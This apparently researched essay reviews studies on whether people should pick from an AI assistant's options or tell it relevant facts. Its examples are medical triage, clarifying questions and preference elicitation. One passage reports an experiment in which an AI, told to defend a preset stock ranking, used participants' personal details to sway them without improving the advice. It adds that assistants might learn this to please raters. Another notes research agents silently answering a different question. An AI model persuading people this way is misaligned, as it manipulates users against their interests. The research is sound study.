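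Alur and colleagues then examined 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine facts. Swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have reduced accuracy in 42 pairs and improved it in only two. The doctors therefore had useful information that the score lacked, although they made more mistakes than the score did. For example, they could ask whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but aren't part of the score.

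This is stronger evidence of private information than a comparison of accuracy, because it rules out that the doctors just interpreted the nine facts better. But it doesn't show that the information had to stay private, since the hospital could add a question about blood thinners to its form. The audit also doesn't show which fact the doctors used, and it is harder to apply when the algorithm uses more data. With 20,000 variables for each borrower, hardly any two borrowers will match exactly, so the auditor has to pair borrowers who are only similar.

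### The value of unused information

The audit tests whether people know something extra but doesn't measure how much that knowledge is worth. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* defines the best-case value of additional information and shows how to estimate it from records. The paper uses the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Going without one in the rain loses 100 points and carrying one on a dry day loses 50, so taking the umbrella makes sense only if the chance of rain is above one in three.

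Suppose an AI forecasts a 30 per cent chance of rain, and a person who goes out without an umbrella loses 30 points on average. If they look out of the window first, they see a dark sky on 40 per cent of such days, when the chance of rain is really 60 per cent, and a clear sky on the rest, when it is 10 per cent. If they take the umbrella when the sky is dark, they lose 20 points on average, and if they leave it at home when the sky is clear, they lose 10. Their average loss across all these days is 14 points, which is 16 fewer than if they always went without the umbrella.

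Researchers estimate this value from past decisions by training two models. One predicts outcomes from the AI's recommendations alone, and the other also uses people's decisions. Researchers then work out the best action under each model and compare the results. If the second model leads to better actions, people's decisions contain information that the AI's recommendations don't reflect. Researchers can also reverse the comparison to find information in the AI's recommendations that people fail to use.

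This method doesn't distinguish private knowledge from better use of shared data, because people's decisions may help only by correcting the AI's mistakes about data it already had. To isolate private knowledge, researchers would have to give both models everything the AI saw.

### Applying these methods to a menu

Both methods require the outcome of each case, and Alur and colleagues warn that their audit doesn't allow for decisions that affect the outcome. Taking an umbrella doesn't change whether it rains, but a group that picks the bistro never finds out how the evening would have gone at the upstairs restaurant. Records of people's picks from an assistant's menu therefore contain results only for the options they took.

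The retail experiments suggest a solution, because the companies sometimes applied the algorithm's decision in randomly selected cases where a person would have chosen differently. For low-stakes choices, an assistant's developer could randomly show some people the full menu and others only the top pick, then ask everyone the next day how their option turned out. The difference in average results would estimate the value of choosing. To separate private knowledge from general judgement, the developer could add a third group, for whom strangers pick from the same menu after reading only the original request.

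## Telling the system the fact instead of choosing

The organiser of the dinner could type "one of us is on crutches" before the assistant lists any restaurants. As shown earlier, this is at least as good as choosing by hand if telling the assistant takes no effort and it uses the fact properly. This is the strongest objection to relying on the person to choose, but it holds only if people mention the facts that matter, the assistant changes its suggestions to fit them, and people check the new suggestions as carefully as they would the old ones.

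### What people leave out

The clearest evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can compare the advice with a known diagnosis. In an Oxford-led study by Bean and colleagues, members of the public acted out written medical scenarios with help from a chatbot, so they had the relevant facts in front of them. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) report in *SymptomAI* that language models were right 94.9 per cent of the time when they read the scenarios directly, but 34.5 per cent of the time when people passed on the information in conversation. Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Better Health Conversations* that people did no better with the chatbots than without them. Both papers attribute the drop mainly to people's difficulty in giving the models the information the models needed.

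People can also make mistakes after the assistant replies, by rejecting good advice. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* looked at how well members of the public judge the urgency of medical problems. A good symptom-checking app made their decisions more accurate, though not quite as accurate as the app's own. ChatGPT didn't improve their decisions. But people often ignored incorrect recommendations, especially from ChatGPT, so making the final decision themselves also protected them from some bad advice.

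People may tell a machine less than they would tell a person. The University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people wrote reports of headaches or flu-like symptoms. Some believed a doctor would read their report, and others believed a chatbot would. Reports for the chatbot were less useful for judging urgency and about a tenth shorter (228.7 characters on average, compared with 255.6). The quality also dropped among people who actually had the symptoms. The researchers suggest that people expect a machine to overlook what is unusual about them, doubt its abilities or worry about their privacy. These explanations are plausible, but the reported results don't show which is right.

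A request often gives no sign that anything is missing. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous requests, which have several possible meanings, from underspecified ones, which are clear but omit something needed for the answer. "A central, lively restaurant for tonight" is underspecified. The assistant can silently assume that everyone can climb stairs, and the organiser has no way of knowing. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) adds that people often leave out what seems obvious to them. Someone who spent the morning at the hospital with the injured guest may be especially likely to forget that the assistant doesn't know about the injury.

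More thorough assistants can also have this problem. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested three research agents, which search for sources and write reports. When a query lacked detail, an agent could return a well-cited answer to a different or broader question, usually without mentioning that it lacked information.

### When the assistant asks

An assistant can ask people for the right facts instead of relying on them to volunteer them. Breda and colleagues tested this between June 2025 and April 2026 by randomly assigning 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five versions of a symptom-checking assistant. One version let the user lead the conversation, as with an ordinary chatbot. Two others worked through the questions that doctors learn to ask, such as when a symptom began and what makes it worse. The last two generated their own questions.

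The researchers counted the assistant as correct if its five suggestions included the diagnosis that the participant reported receiving from a health professional. All four versions that interviewed the user were more accurate than the one that let the user lead, by 27.57 per cent on average. The versions with standard questions were right 77.5 per cent of the time and those with improvised questions 72.1 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

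The study supports the idea that telling an assistant relevant facts improves its suggestions, at least when the assistant asks for those facts. But it measured the assistant's diagnoses, not what people did with them. Medicine also has a tested list of questions, and nobody has an equivalent for farewell presents or letters to landlords. The assistants that improvised their questions did well too, but they were still asking about symptoms, which doctors have written about extensively.

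People seem to like being asked for context. Sayres and colleagues interviewed 33 people about their own health questions, and they valued an assistant that did this even if the answer came several turns later. In a further study, 130 people tried both an ordinary assistant and one that asked more questions, without knowing which was which. They rated the questioning assistant as more helpful and better tailored to their situation. That assistant also showed its best answer so far in a separate column, so the layout may explain part of the difference. The study didn't check whether the advice was right.

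### Deciding what to ask

An assistant shouldn't ask for facts that it could look up. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, studied simulated customer service for shops and airlines. If a traveller asks for a later flight, for example, only the traveller knows how much later, but the airline's system has the ticket number. In 19,022 steps from such conversations, 89.1 per cent of the cases concerned information that the assistant could check for itself, and 10.9 per cent information that only the user had.

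Their method imagines several versions of what the user might want and predicts the assistant's next action under each. Write H for uncertainty about that action. Then

total H = disagreement between the versions + average H within each version.

If different versions call for different actions, the assistant asks the user. If the versions agree but the right action is still unclear, the assistant looks for evidence elsewhere. If there is little disagreement between versions and little uncertainty about the right action, it acts.

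With this method, the assistant would ask about stairs at the dinner only if it imagined a group with a guest who couldn't climb them. If one group in ten has such a guest, ten independently imagined groups would all lack one about 35 per cent of the time. The assistant would then find no disagreement and recommend the upstairs restaurant. If exactly one of the ten groups needed the bistro, the disagreement would be 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split, and the assistant would ask only if its developers had set the threshold low enough.

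In Li and colleagues' tests, an agent using this method completed 28.17 per cent of tasks on average, more than with any earlier method they compared. The agent used small models, and another language model played the user. A simulated user with a scripted goal can't forget a fact or feel embarrassed about it, so the results are weak evidence of how much a real person would disclose.

Each question also gains less on average when the fact it asks about is rarer. In the dinner example, a question about stairs gains an average of 5.6 points, because one group in ten gains 56. Suppose instead there are 50 unusual facts, each of which affects one group in 500 and loses that group 56 points if the assistant misses it. Together they matter as much as the stairs, but asking about any one of them gains only about 0.11 points on average. Few organisers would answer 50 questions before dinner. A general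 question such as "Is there anything else I should know?" covers all 50 facts, but it works only if the organiser remembers the relevant one.

### What people check after answering questions

Clarifying questions can improve an assistant's answers while making people less careful with those answers. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a flat or a place for a group dinner. Half received an answer straight away, while the other half first answered two clarifying questions about their preferences.

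Each decision had three parts, and each part had a fixed requirement and an open preference. For example, a smart lock had to be installed within a week, but participants could choose to fit it themselves or have someone do it. The researchers wrote the answers in advance with a language model. One of each participant's three answers met every requirement, and the other two each broke one. An answer might match a participant's preference for fitting the lock themselves but recommend a lock that took two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen beside the answer, so participants could find the mistake by comparing the two.

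| | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing an answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Named the mistake when requesting changes | 38% | 30% |
| Said afterwards that they had noticed the mistake | 50% | 40% |

The differences in reviewing time and acceptance were statistically significant. The differences in naming and noticing the mistake could be due to chance.

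Participants who had answered questions felt that the assistant understood them better, and saw less need to double-check its answers. They were also most likely to miss mistakes on topics it had asked about, accepting 60 per cent of answers with such a mistake, compared with 43 per cent when the mistake was elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question makes that part of the decision feel settled, or that people look less closely at a paragraph that follows their stated wishes. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

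But the questions didn't clearly make people worse at telling good answers from bad ones. People accepted correct answers more often than flawed ones by 22 percentage points without questions and 24 points with them. The questions seem to have made people more willing to accept answers of both kinds. Whether this does harm depends on how much the questions improve the answers. Because people accepted 39% of flawed answers without questions and 52% with them, asking reduces the number of flawed answers they accept only if it removes more than a quarter of the flaws (39/52 = 0.75). Zheng and colleagues deliberately kept the number of flaws the same in both groups, so their experiment can't show whether real questions remove that many.

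The stakes were also imaginary and the researchers supplied the requirements, so someone choosing for their own guests might check more carefully. The study still identifies a risk for an organiser who mentions the crutches and gets a step-free restaurant in reply. The answer fits the fact they gave, so they may not notice that the kitchen closes before the last guest arrives.

### When personal details change the argument but not the advice

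An assistant can also use what people tell it to make the same advice more persuasive. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people with some investing experience to rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. All three were reasonable choices. The participants then discussed their rankings with an AI and ranked the companies again.

The researchers assigned the AI one of the six possible rankings in advance and told it to argue for it. For half of the participants, the AI also received personal details such as the participant's age, job, income, household and values, and it had to connect every reply to at least one fact about the person's life. The AI's ranking and the evidence about the companies didn't depend on these details.

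When the AI used participants' personal details, 59.2 per cent of them changed their ranking, compared with 35.0 per cent when it didn't. The researchers measured the distance between a participant's ranking and the AI's by adding up how many places apart the two rankings put each company. For example, B, A, C is a distance of 2 from A, B, C. With three companies, the distance can be 0, 2 or 4. Participants started about 2.65 away from the AI on average. They moved 1.48 towards it (roughly 56 per cent of the starting distance) when it used their details, and 0.98 (roughly 37 per cent) when it didn't.

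Participants who received personalised arguments said the AI had influenced them more, but they didn't rate its advice as more correct or the AI as more trustworthy. The researchers had fixed the ranking before the conversation, so the personal details couldn't have improved it, and the extra movement shows only persuasion. The AI was instructed to defend a ranking, which makes this a harsher test than ordinary use, but an assistant could learn to do something similar without such instructions if personal touches please raters.

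If the organiser mentions the crutches, the assistant might still recommend the upstairs restaurant, adding that its comfortable chairs would suit someone with an injured leg. It would have considered the injury but not the stairs. The organiser can check by asking what the assistant would have recommended without the fact, and why the fact did or didn't change its ranking. The explanation may be unreliable, but if the first choice is unchanged, the organiser has good reason to look again at the stairs.

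### Written preferences and past choices

Some knowledge is hard to pass on because people can't describe it well. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared two ways of telling an AI what someone wants. Their 267 participants chose between lotteries in 13 pairs, wrote instructions for an AI that would choose for them in similar pairs, and then made their own choices in 13 new pairs. The researchers gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 the earlier choices and another the written instructions, and counted how often each correctly predicted the new choices.

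| What the AI received | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |

Two earlier choices could be as useful as the written instructions, provided they came from the harder pairs. Two choices from the easy pairs raised accuracy only to 68 per cent. Most people answer an easy question in the same way, so their answers reveal little about how they differ.

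A harder choice can reveal something precise that the person might not think to write. If someone takes a certain $40 over a 50% chance of $100, the AI learns that the gamble is worth no more than $40 to them, although it pays $50 on average. A second choice with different prizes narrows the possibilities further. An instruction such as "I like a good chance of winning, but I also want a high prize" would fit someone who took either option in the first choice. Participants often wrote general instructions like this, and used words like "highest" and "chance" much more often than Claude did in the instructions it wrote.

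The problem was mostly in people's writing, since written instructions could be effective. When Claude wrote instructions based on a participant's 13 choices, another copy of Claude used them to predict 73 per cent of the new choices, about as many as it predicted from the 13 choices themselves. But Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, while the participants' averaged 239. When the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.4, that model's instructions did no better than people's own.

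Past choices were especially helpful for people whose decisions didn't follow the standard theory of rational choice. For example, someone may prefer a certain prize to a larger, riskier one, but reverse that preference when both prizes become proportionally less likely. For each such pattern in a participant's early choices, predictions from instructions were 4.1 percentage points less accurate, and predictions from choices were 2.6 points less accurate. Ellis and Huang suggest that more complicated preferences are harder to put into words.

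People also struggled to judge which method would serve them better. Among those for whom one method did better, 56 per cent picked it, which isn't clearly better than chance. So people who feel sure they have explained themselves well may be mistaken.

The experiment concerns attitudes to risk, which are a lasting taste, so its result supports giving an assistant examples of what we like. It doesn't support withholding facts that are easy to state. It also suggests combining choosing with telling. A tenant who picks one of three drafts to a landlord shows the assistant which tone is right, and the assistant can then revise that draft. Ellis and Huang didn't test this, and two letters differ in much more complicated ways than the two lotteries in their experiment.

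### What memory and connected records add

AI assistants increasingly receive facts that users didn't type in for the current question. In June 2026, according to Rahman and colleagues, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a personal finance feature that lets people connect their financial accounts and save "financial memories" that the assistant uses in later answers. More than 200 million people a month already ask generative AI for financial advice, so such features could reach many users.

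Nobody has to remember to mention a fact that is already in these records. Li and colleagues' result suggests that many missing facts are in such records, at least in customer service, where companies keep detailed ones. The organiser's bank account might show what the group usually spends on dinner, but probably not that one guest has just lost a job.

More data doesn't guarantee different advice. OpenAI illustrated the finance feature with two answers to the same request about saving money, one generic and one that used the person's location and salary. Rahman and colleagues point out that both recommended spending less and automating savings. That may have been the right advice in both cases, but the personal details changed the presentation more than the substance. The unsafe health advice that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found had a similar problem.

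Records can also contain facts about people that they don't know. Breda and colleagues examined Fitbit data from 1,546 participants whom their assistant had diagnosed with respiratory infections. Measures such as night-time heart rate had changed noticeably in the days before these people described their symptoms, although people can't usually feel such changes. The researchers compared the data with the diagnoses afterwards, but they suggest that a future assistant could use such data to start a conversation before someone feels ill. The assistant would then have the private fact, and the person would need to hear it before choosing.

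### What still needs a person's choice

Telling the system works least well for facts that people remember only when they see an option. Ellis and Huang give the example of a traveller who asks an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent picks one with an extremely long layover, which the traveller didn't think to rule out. If the agent had shown the flight before buying it, the traveller would probably have rejected it at once. The stairs likewise reminded the dinner organiser of the crutches. A short list can replace many questions because each description reminds the reader of particular facts.

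None of these studies measured how often this happens. Zheng and colleagues kept the requirements on the screen, so participants didn't have to remember them. Sayres and colleagues showed people a provisional answer beside the questions, which might have reminded them of relevant facts, but didn't count those facts. To test this directly, researchers could give people a page of facts about some guests and then take it away. A day later, half would write a full request for a restaurant, and the other half would see three options first. The researchers could then count how many of the relevant facts each group used.

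Once someone remembers the fact, they can still tell the assistant and ask for new options, so seeing a menu and choosing from it are separate benefits.

Ellis and Huang's experiment comes closest to testing knowledge that people can't put into words. It shows that people's choices can convey something their descriptions leave out, but only about taste. Nobody in these studies had knowledge like a tenant's unspoken sense of a particular landlord, and the researchers didn't test whether people chose better from a menu than an AI that had read their best description.

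Facts that people withhold on purpose are harder still to study. The Würzburg experiment suggests that people tell a chatbot less, possibly for privacy, but it didn't give anyone a secret to keep and then let them choose. Even the organiser who promised not to reveal a guest's job loss could keep that promise and still give the assistant most of what it needs by asking for somewhere inexpensive. Choosing by hand has a clear advantage only when even that request would reveal too much, such as when the guests can see the conversation.

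These experiments also didn't test events that happen after the assistant has written its options. Breda and colleagues note that a symptom assessment captures a single moment, and that some participants may have described an illness before its clearest signs appeared. But while the assistant is still waiting for an answer, the person can report late news and ask again, so such news is a weak reason to choose by hand. It matters more when an agent acts on its own first choice, because the agent may already have booked the table or bought a nonrefundable plane ticket by the time the news arrives.
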